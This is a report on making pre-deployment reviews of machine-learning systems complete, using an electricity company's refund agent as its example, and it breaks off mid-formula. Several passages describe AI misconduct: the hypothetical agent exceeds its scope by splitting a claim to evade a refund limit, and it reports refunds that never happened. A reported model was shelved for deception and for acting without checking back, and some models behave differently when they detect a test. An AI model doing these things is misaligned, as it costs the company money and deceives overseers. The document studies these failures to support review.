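# Completeness of pre-deployment review for machine-learning models: documenting and covering every component

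## What a pre-deployment review examines and what would make it complete

An organisation carries out a pre-deployment review to decide whether a machine-learning model is ready for use. A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its behaviour from data instead of a programmer's rules, so nobody can tell from the program alone how it will behave. Reviewers therefore have to collect evidence from test results, suppliers' documents, training records and interviews with the people who will work alongside the model. They report to whoever has the authority to approve the release.

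*AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it. The framework calls for a first "go/no-go decision" early, once an organisation understands the setting in which it would use the system. It later calls for another decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. NIST's companion guide, *Manage*, describes formally weighing risks against benefits as standard practice and warns that an AI system may be the wrong solution for the task, so a review can end in a decision to solve the problem some other way.

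A review can also end in conditional approval. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, says that banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent business need forces them to start sooner, sound practice is to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so for a chatbot it is useful only as an analogy.

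### How a review differs from testing and from monitoring

Developers test a model throughout its construction to improve it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages: managing the data, training the model, verifying it on data it has not seen, and deploying it inside a larger system. During training, engineers repeatedly evaluate the model to adjust the training procedure, and they call this "model validation". Ashmore et al. point out that software engineers use "validation" for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A reviewer who reads that a model "passed validation" should find out which meaning is intended.

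When a model tests poorly during development, the team keeps working on it. A pre-deployment review is meant to determine whether the current model is good enough for one particular use, and its builders are poorly placed to judge this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, recommends that a separate team do the review with data it collects itself.

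Monitoring begins after release and covers what reviewers could not observe beforehand. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that incoming data shifts, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find unintended uses. Before release, reviewers can still check that somebody has a plan for responding to these changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deployment as a stage with clear criteria for release, update and retraction, so an organisation should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a system.

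### The model and the system around it

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human oversight, to handle its customer service. The company buys a base model, a general-purpose model that another firm has trained on very large amounts of data. It trains this model further on records of its own customer calls, writes standing instructions for it and connects it to the billing system. The agent can look up an account, explain a bill and issue a refund of up to £200. Staff handle larger refunds.

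The base model only produces text. Software around the model detects a refund request in that text, compares the amount with the limit and passes the request to the billing system, which moves the money. If someone types an extra zero into the limit, the system can pay out £2,000 even though the model and its test scores haven't changed.

This is the difference between a model and a system, which is the trained model plus everything else it runs with in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also counts the operators and their organisation as part of the deployed system. On that view, the review should cover the staff who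 approve the larger refunds.

Much existing testing covers only the model. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that AI coding agents are "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems", and lists memory, permissions and the screens on which people review the agent's work among the things their reliability depends on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems on cognitive abilities, predicts that model-only results will become steadily less informative because they do not show how a system performs with its tools. The textbook chapter *Safety* goes further, arguing that a model by itself can be neither safe nor unsafe, since harm arises only when software acts on the world or people act on its output. The electricity company cannot tell from the base model's scores whether its refunds will be correct.

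### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Instance at the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Any part of the deployed system whose failure could change its behaviour, including data, software, settings and people as well as the trained model | The £200 limit, a single number in a settings file |
| Known property | A statement about a component for which the reviewers hold evidence from conditions that match its intended use | "The refund software rejects any request above £200." Testers sent such requests through the release version, connected to a full copy of the billing system |
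| Assumed property | A statement about a component that the review relies on without such evidence | "The base model keeps to its instructions when a customer argues." The supplier tested this in general conversation, never in billing disputes |
| Coverage | The share of listed components that the review has examined, with or without weights for consequence | 18 of 20 listed components, or 90% |
| Completeness | The condition in which every component that matters is on the list, and the reviewers have either examined it or left it out for a reason they recorded | The reviewers skip the table of office opening hours and record why: an error there could send a customer to a closed office but could not move money |
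| Discounting | A reviewer's decision, stated or unstated, to give a component little or no examination because the reviewer takes it to be safe, unimportant or someone else's job | A reviewer passes over the billing database because clerks have used it for ten years without trouble |

Whether a property is known or assumed depends on the intended use as much as on the evidence. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, an international quality standard, which asks for objective evidence that a thing meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". Even if the supplier's tests are excellent and the claim that the base model holds firm against an angry customer is true, the claim remains an assumption until somebody tests the model on billing disputes. A known property can also become an assumption again when the supplier ships a new version of the model, because the earlier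 results describe a component that the company no longer runs.

Coverage needs a little arithmetic. Give each listed component *i* a weight *wᵢ* for the consequences of its failure, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the reviewers examined it and 0 if they did not. Then

coverage = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

If a review examines 18 of 20 components and weights them all equally, coverage is 90%. If the two unexamined components are the base model and the billing database, and the reviewers weight these at 10 each and everything else at 1, coverage is 18/38, or about 47%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so a weighted figure means little unless the reviewers publish them with it. Both figures leave out any component that nobody listed, so a team can reach 100% by keeping its list short.

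### Three ways a review falls short

**A component is missing from the list.** Late in development, the company's engineers let the agent save notes about each customer and read them at the next contact, but nobody adds the notes to the list of components. A customer writes that a supervisor has already approved a refund. The agent saves this as a fact and relies on it in the next week's conversation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that when an agent retains information, what is being tested changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. Reviewers who approved the agent with an empty memory have no evidence about how it behaves once it has saved notes. NIST's framework asks organisations to map risks for all components, including third-party software and data. This matters because, according to the National Academies,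 safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge" of the system.

**A component can be listed without having been examined.** The base model's row looks like the others, with a name, a version number and a link to the supplier's documents, but no one at the company has tested the model. This problem is more likely with bought components, partly because suppliers often withhold the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that difficulty but still describes it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to have its own staff or outsiders validate it.

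**Reviewers examine a component under conditions unlike its use.** Suppose testers connect a customer-service agent to a stand-in for the billing system that returns "success" for every request. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the testers record a pass. In service, the real billing system sometimes fails to respond and no refund is issued, but the agent may still send the same message. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the outcome of a test, which is the final state of the world, such as an entry in a booking system, from the text in which the agent says it has made the booking.

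There is evidence that tests can miss problems that matter in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models, after further training to sound warm or empathetic, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating a user's incorrect beliefs. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A company that trains its agent to be kind to customers could therefore make it less accurate, and might not see this in the standard scores. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, so an artificial test may change the behaviour that reviewers are trying to observe.

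Testing parts only separately has the same fault, because they work together once the system is in service. Suppose the refund software correctly rejects every request above £200, and a customer has a claim for £600. The model, which the company trained to be helpful, submits three requests for £200 each. The software meets its specification and the model resolves the complaint, but the company pays out £600 without any member of staff seeing it. The chapter *Safety* lists unanticipated interactions of this kind among the ordinary causes of accidents, even where each component works as specified. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of agents in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers. Classical software testing supports claims about a whole system with evidence about its components and tests of a bounded set of interactions, but an agent's failures often arise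 from the way planning, memory, tools and users combine over many steps. They still consider component tests necessary. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends adding complete, realistic runs in an environment as close to production as possible, and one such run with a £600 claim might well have exposed the split refund.

A long report can still have all three faults. For example, the electricity company's review might run to 300 pages. Two hundred reproduce the supplier's documents about the base model, which nobody at the company tested. Ninety record conversations with the stand-in billing system. The last ten list the components but omit the agent's saved notes. A manager skimming the report before a meeting would probably find it thorough.

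Published research is similarly lopsided. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern behavioural evaluation and only 14 concern whether evidence stays valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts do not measure quality. But they suggest that a team that builds its review from the most readily available methods will have many ways to score an agent's behaviour and very few ways to decide when those scores are out of date.

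### Completeness as a matter of degree

No review examines everything, because time is limited and a system has no natural smallest part. The refund software consists of functions, which call libraries that outside developers wrote, which run on an operating system with parts of its own. The base model depends on training data, which depends on millions of documents and the people who selected and labelled them. Someone has to decide where to stop dividing the system, and the number of components depends on that decision.

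Some questions also cannot be answered before release. The National Academies give the example of a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Engineers can measure its error rate only on novelties they already know about, and the result holds only if those represent the novelties to come, which nobody can check in advance. The electricity company has the same problem with next year's refund scam. According to the chapter *Safety*, no method of searching for hazards is guaranteed to find them all, so safety engineers aim to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk rather than the absence of risk.

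A review is complete when someone has chosen and recorded everything it omits. NIST's framework tells organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks and to document those they will not or cannot measure. The Federal Reserve allows a bank to do little about a model it judges immaterial, provided that the bank identifies the model and watches for conditions that would make it material. How much a review may omit depends on what the system can do. The Singapore Consensus ties the criteria for release to an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the range of actions it can take. An agent that only explains bills could be deployed with gaps in its review that would be reckless for an agent that pays out money.

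A team could write "no time" in fifteen of twenty rows, and its review would still be complete on a literal reading of the definition. Its coverage would be only 25%, so completeness and coverage need to appear together. The person who approves the release can read the fifteen reasons and send the team back to do more work. That person can't do the same for the notes that the agent keeps about its customers, because the review has no row for them.

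## Setting the stages of a review and deciding who signs off

The person who approves a release can send a team back only if the organisation has given that person the power to refuse. Refusing early also means less rework, because engineers have not yet built much on top of the doubtful part. Organisations therefore split a review into stages separated by gates, where a model may not move on until named people approve it. Engineers, banks and AI laboratories have each developed their own arrangements. Most of these deal mainly with the model, but the electricity company also needs somebody to review the £200 limit.

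### Readiness levels for machine learning

NASA grades how ready a technology is before flying it. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the idea to machine learning because they considered NASA's process "overkill" for most projects. Their scale has ten levels, each ending with a review, and the review panel widens as a project moves from research towards customers.

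| Level | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and a plan for getting data | The head of the research team alone judges whether the idea is sound and useful |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers check scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Trials in simulated conditions; a formal list of requirements | Results must be reproducible and bear out the earlier claims |
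| 3. System development | Sturdier prototype code | Engineers join and check interfaces, documentation and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Trials on real data from the intended use | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product staff | All the earlier verification steps must be finished |
| 6. Application development | Code fit for customers | Code quality, product requirements, data specifications, legal compliance |
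| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8. Flight-ready | Demonstration of the final form under expected conditions | Every requirement, before a panel of all stakeholders |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updates | Owners and stakeholders repeat the review at regular intervals |

A company that buys its base model has little to do at the research levels. Its real tests come at levels 6 to 8.

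At level 6 the reviewers examine the code, the new product requirements, the data pipeline specifications and the promised service levels, and revisit the ethical questions from level 4. Legal compliance is compulsory at this gate. The electricity company would have to show that it may lawfully train a model on records of its customers' calls. The team should also have decided by now where the model will run and whether fixed rules will restrict it, since deciding later can force changes that delay the release.

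Hidden assumptions in a model tend to cause trouble at level 7, when engineers connect it to other systems, so Lavin and colleagues think it unsafe to leave the work to software engineers alone. They recommend a balance of infrastructure engineers and applied-AI engineers, with quality-assurance staff overseeing the data from this level onwards. The reviewers concentrate on the tests. Metamorphic tests check whether a system's outputs relate to each other as they should when the input changes. For example, a customer who words the same £80 refund request in two ways should get the same decision. Other tests check for faulty data at several points in the pipeline, so that the team can find it before the model's scores drop.

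The level 8 panel reviews the evidence that the system meets every technical and product requirement, then decides whether and when to deploy. Lavin and colleagues ask for a panel that represents all the stakeholders. At the electricity company that would mean at least finance, legal staff, the billing engineers and the call centre. The team can gather evidence for the panel beforehand by running the agent in shadow mode, in which the agent receives real customer messages but nobody acts on its answers.

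The framework is unusually firm about components. Data pipelines and software modules have levels of their own, and a system takes the level of its least mature part:

level of the system = min (level of each component).

Suppose the refund software has reached level 8 and the notes that the agent saves about customers are still at level 3. The whole agent is then at level 3, the minimum across its parts. By contrast, neglecting one part in twenty lowers unweighted coverage by only five percentage points. Both measures miss any part that nobody listed.

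Any change to a component after release sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. If the company's engineers switched on saved notes in the agent's second month, they would have to repeat the integration tests. This rule is demanding for a team that ships changes every week, and I suspect many teams would be tempted to call a change too small to count.

The evidence for the framework is a set of projects that Lavin and colleagues describe, such as a tool that helps pathologists inspect brain tissue. Early reviews showed that the tool needed confidence scores and a human expert in the loop, which teams often discover only in late trials. Such cases suggest that the method is workable, but they don't show how many failures it prevents. A company that adopts the levels should also decide in advance whose refusal is final, because a large panel can easily settle for a compromise.

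### Independent validation in banks

From 2011 until April 2026, US banks took their standard for model validation from SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve supervisory letter. Under that letter, the people who validated a model were generally neither its developers nor its users, and had no stake in whether it passed. They also needed enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The letter's term for this combination was "effective challenge". Validation covered a model's inputs, processing and reports, whether the bank had built or bought the model. Banks commonly sorted their models into tiers by importance, so a model used to set capital reserves received a full validation and a minor forecasting tool received a light one.

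On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which contains the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the principle that effort should follow risk, but gives banks more freedom to decide how to apply it. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same guidance to the banks it supervises and added that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A validator's power to stop a model therefore depends on the bank's own rules.

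The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. If a bank built the electricity company's agent, the guidance would cover neither the base model nor the £200 limit. The regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use generative and agentic AI, so this may change. Until it does, the withdrawn letter is the better template for the electricity company, because it called for validators to follow a model from its inputs to its reports. The company could also tier the components, examining the refund software fully and the table of office opening hours only briefly.

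### Internal algorithmic audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020), by a group working mainly at Google, instead proposes auditors who work for the company building the system but not on the team building it. They follow the project during development, and their audit has five stages.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors study the intended use and ask whom it could harm. They write an ethical review of the use and an assessment of its social impact.
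2. **Mapping.** They work out who is involved in building the system and whom it affects, and they interview the engineers about how the work is really done. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a table of the ways in which a system could fail, with the likelihood and severity of each.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They draw up a checklist of the documents that ought to exist, including model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset.
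4. **Testing.** They try out the system themselves, including with hostile inputs, and rank the risks they find.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the expectations from the first stage and agree on a plan to fix what is wrong. A summary report and a file of the project's design history complete the record.

The interviews are the part of the audit most likely to reveal an unlisted component. An auditor who asks the electricity company's engineers how the agent handles repeat callers will probably learn about the saved notes, even though no document mentions them. The auditor can then record in the failure analysis what a false note could do. The five stages do not guarantee this, since an auditor may examine only the model, but they do include interviews with the people who know the components.

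Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share some of their employer's interests, but these auditors can see training data and unfinished versions of a model that outsiders seldom see, and can raise a problem before it harms anyone. The audit process ends in a report and a plan, so a company that wants its auditors to be able to stop a release has to grant them that power separately.

### Gates at the frontier laboratories

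Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their gates matter to the electricity company because its base model may have passed through them before the company bought it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says a safety review must evaluate both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and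 how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

Public release requires more evaluations, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by third parties. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitoring raised while staff used the model. The electricity company could cheaply copy this middle stage of staff use. If call-centre staff used the agent for a month and approved every refund by hand, the panel at the last gate would have real disputes to examine.

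OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether to deploy a model that might enable severe harm. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, and assesses how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive or a delegate then decides.

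The advisory group cannot refuse a release. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Formally, then, only the executive responsible for the business and a less closely involved board can stop a launch. Because advisers depend on that executive for their seats, they may hesitate to object.

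It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the work behind the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's process covers classifiers, access rules and monitoring as well as the model, and a significant new feature can reopen the review. But the Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Any mistake in a refund limit would fall far below that threshold, so the process gives the customer some assurance about catastrophic harm but almost none about billing errors.

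In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, and protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. On-site assessors have a chance to examine parts that are not visible in the finished product. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the chief executive still decides whether to release a model.

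The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind and promised to publish regular risk reports, some of which outside experts would review. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) once a model reaches a critical level of capability. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Both companies keep the final decision in-house and focus their reviews on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards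 against them.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes moving the first gate earlier still. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### A gate that held

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for directions. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations,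 one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

Both faults would matter to the electricity company. An agent that exceeds its scope might split a £600 claim into three refunds, and an agent that misreports its actions might fail to report the split honestly. Skill scores would not have revealed either fault. OpenAI had earlier described Astra as state-of-the-art at professional work and software engineering, and a buyer would have noticed that first.

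OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a company can refuse its own product shortly before launch. It is weaker evidence that the company's review gates work in general, because a refusal makes the news, while a model that reviewers wrongly approved may go unnoticed for months. The same people could also have chosen to release the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

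### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to document or review their models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newest state laws in the table.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models | Technical documentation, and information for firms that build on the model | The model |
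| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Technical documentation of the whole system | The system and its components |
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | The model and its safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The model and its safeguards |
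| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer's safety practices |

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the model's design, training process, data, intended uses and energy consumption. Providers give some entries to downstream firms, which build on the model, and keep others for regulators. If the electricity company's supplier has signed the code, the company should ask for the entries meant for downstream firms, which will help with one row of the component list.

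OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the EU code, turns such duties into a procedure. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For models under the EU Act, it updates its report if further training or a new integration materially undermines the earlier judgement. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

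Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems cover a system part by part. The provider must explain how the software components feed into one another, which pre-trained tools came from third parties, where the data came from, and how people will oversee the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for the uses they list, so a provider should confirm which date now applies. For many of those uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

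A customer-service agent that issues refunds is probably not on the high-risk list, and the electricity company doesn't train frontier models, so none of the laws in the table is likely to require the company to examine the £200 limit. Ordinary consumer and data-protection law still applies to what the agent does. If the company wants every component reviewed, it will have to write that rule itself.

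### Independence and knowledge

The people who know a system best usually want it to ship. The electricity company's engineers can explain how a refund request travels from the model to the billing system, but they have also spent a year building the system. An outsider with no stake in the launch may never learn that the agent saves notes. OpenAI's embedded assessors and the internal auditors described by Raji and colleagues are two attempts to combine knowledge of the system with independence from the launch. The first brings outsiders in, and the second moves insiders away from the project. Both kinds of reviewer still depend on the company, the outsiders for access and the internal auditors for their salaries.

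SR 11-7 let developers and users do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically. A company therefore need not find one person who is both independent and knowledgeable about the model, because knowledge matters most for finding the components and independence for deciding what counts as enough evidence.

At the electricity company, the engineers could draw up the component list and present the evidence for each row. A reviewer from outside the project would then interview them, add whatever was missing and choose which tests to repeat. The head of customer service, whose budget assumes that the agent will launch in spring, should give evidence but not sign alone. The finance director, who must account for wrong refunds, is a better choice for the final signature. The director's approval should list the version of every component it covers and the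 changes that would cancel it. A refusal should go to the board in writing, so that nobody can quietly seek approval from someone else.

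## Listing the components of the system

The finance director can approve a version of every component only if somebody has listed the components. The model is the obvious first entry, but it is usually a small part of what a company runs. Sculley and colleagues at Google made this argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), with a diagram that shows machine-learning code as a small box among much larger ones for data collection, configuration, serving, monitoring and other work. They suggested, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects general-purpose packages to everything else. They also warned that engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought, and the electricity company's £200 limit is configuration.

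### Following a message through the system

A practical way to build the list is to follow one customer's message through the system and write down everything that reads, changes or stores it. Suppose a customer writes that the company charged her twice for March. The serving software, which runs the model and carries messages to and from it, receives her message, and an input filter checks it for abuse and for attempts to plant false instructions. The serving software then combines the message with the system prompt (the company's standing instructions) and pages from the retrieval index (a searchable store of tariffs and policies), and gives all of this to the model. The model writes a reply and may also write a refund request, which the serving software passes to the refund tool. Finally, an output filter checks the reply for other customers' personal details.

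Other software and people deal with the message outside its direct path. An activity monitor looks for unusual patterns, such as thirty refunds to one address. Logs record each step, and a rollback procedure restores the previous version if something goes wrong. Staff take over larger refunds and conversations with customers who ask for a person.

Engineers should trace a real message through the release version, because documents can be wrong. *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of Partnership on AI's guide to documenting machine-learning systems, gives the example of one team writing that a system keeps no logs while another team upstream is logging. The guide also recommends documenting the surrounding non-AI software that affects how the model operates.

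A tester who sends the agent a single message would not discover its saved notes. To find them, the tester has to write again a week later and inspect everything the model reads. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, names tools, instructions and memory as the main components of a single agent, so a reviewer should ask about memory if the list has no entry for it. The list below assumes that the engineers then mention the notes and the company switches them off for the launch. It therefore has twelve entries, and switching the notes back on would add a thirteenth.

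### Parts that exist only in training

Some components are used only before the system goes into service, so the team can't find them by following a message through it. The team has to trace the training data back to its source. At the electricity company, software removed names and account numbers from the transcripts of customer calls, and data labellers, people hired to mark examples, recorded which calls the clerks had handled well. Later in training, a grader (a second model) scored the agent's practice answers, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. The grader doesn't run in the finished system, but if it scored polite answers above correct ones, the agent has learned to favour politeness over correctness.

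*Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) separates the data used in development from the data a system receives in operation, because engineers may store and prepare the two differently. For example, the company trained its agent on transcribed speech, but its customers will type.

Siebert and colleagues divide a system into model, data, system, infrastructure and environment views, with users included in the environment. They developed these views using software that sorts purchase requests at Fujitsu, where a monitoring system detected wrong classifications and a set of expert rules corrected them. They point out that the quality of the monitoring also needs to be assessed, which is a good reason to give the activity monitor a row. A team that has finished its list can check whether any of the five views has no components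 listed.

### The twelve components

| Component | What it does | What it could do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes replies and refund requests | Agrees with a customer who has misread the bill |
| Fine-tuning data | Trained the model further; includes the labellers' marks and the filtering of the transcripts | Teaches the agent to refund anyone who threatens to leave, because clerks used to do so |
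| Training grader | Scored practice answers during training | Gave high scores to polite answers that were false |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Omits the rule against splitting a claim |
| Retrieval index | Supplies tariffs, policies and opening hours | Supplies last year's prices |
| Refund tool | Checks the limit and sends requests to the billing system | Pays twice when the billing system is slow to answer |
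| Input filter | Blocks abuse and planted instructions | Blocks honest customers who swear about a bill |
| Output filter | Removes other people's details from replies | Misses an address written in an unusual format |
| Activity monitor | Raises alerts about unusual patterns | Sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody reads |
| Serving software | Runs the model and assembles what it reads | Cuts the oldest text from a long conversation, including the instructions |
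| Logging and rollback | Records each step and restores earlier versions | Restores the old model but leaves the new system prompt in place |
| Staff who take over | Decide on refunds above £200 and handle difficult cases | Approve whatever the agent recommends because the queue is long |

### Where to stop dividing

Dividing the same agent more finely could give twenty rows instead of twelve, with separate entries for the £200 limit, the connection to the billing database and the table of opening hours.

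A part gets its own row if someone can change it without changing the rest, or if a different person has to answer for it. At the electricity company, the engineers who own the refund tool also set its limit and release the two together, so one row is enough. If the finance department could edit the limit from its own screen, the limit would need a separate row. A part doesn't have to be divided further if testers can examine it as a whole by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. The base model is a natural place to stop because, as Siebert and colleagues note, engineers can't cut a neural network into smaller networks and reuse them as modules.

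Ordinary software often contains hundreds of outside libraries, and people shouldn't have to list them by hand. Tools can generate a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the parts in a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, says the list should include indirect dependencies, the libraries that other libraries need, and sets no minimum depth. The company can keep one row for the serving software and attach its SBOM.

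The team should settle how to divide the system into components before the review begins, because the division affects coverage. Suppose reviewers have examined nine of the twelve components, or 75%. If they then split one of those nine into nine smaller components, they have examined 17 of 20, or 85%, without doing any more work.

### Components that cannot be opened

If the supplier hosts the base model and the company can only send it text and receive replies, the model still gets one row, and the team should mark any information it can't find. CISA asks people who write SBOMs to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. This distinction is useful in a negotiation because a supplier that is withholding its list of training datasets could disclose it under a confidentiality agreement, but one that never kept a list could not.

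Reviewers may be unable to find out even the settings of a hosted model. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, identifies each system by its serving route, the path a request takes to the model, because the model's name is not specific enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its record lists the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, as the provider's default because the provider does not expose the number. The random seed, which would help testers repeat a run exactly, is unavailable for every system in the record. The electricity company should likewise write "provider default, value unknown" rather than guess.

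### Making sure that the reviewed version ships

A cryptographic hash is better evidence of what is installed than a version number, which shows only what somebody intended to install. A program computes the hash, a short string, from the contents of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest that lists a hash for each component of an agent, including its model, system prompt, tools, retrieval documents and software dependencies. A program then hashes the components in the running system and compares the results with the manifest. For example, if an electricity company includes its agent's settings file in the manifest and someone later mistypes the £200 refund limit as £2,000, the program will find a mismatch before any customer receives the larger refund.

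The check covers only what the manifest lists. When Su and colleagues changed the temperature, which their manifest omitted, the hashes still matched even though many of the agent's answers had changed. Harmless edits also cause mismatches. A reworded system prompt failed the check although the agent behaved as before, so a person has to decide whether each mismatch calls for another review. Reviewing only the agent's answers cannot replace the check, because an alteration can leave the answers to ordinary test questions intact. Su and colleagues found that AI judges accepted most of the altered systems for this reason.

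Several of the twelve components need other arrangements. The retrieval index has to change whenever prices do, so the company should record a hash of the copy that reviewers tested and also review the procedure for updating the index. For the grader, the company can hash the model and its scoring instructions and keep both with the training records. For staff, the approval can give the date of their written instructions and the number of people on each shift. Test records need a hash too. *IBIB* hashes the tasks, reference answers and settings of each run together, leaving out the creation time so that an unchanged plan keeps the same hash.

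A hosted model is the hardest component to list because the company has no file to hash. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how providers change the weights, system prompts, filters and serving software without changing the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Because the name stayed the same, researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

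Ristea and Mavroudis put the requirement formally. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that a person reaches by using the name *i* in the circumstances *c*, such as a particular date, region or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if

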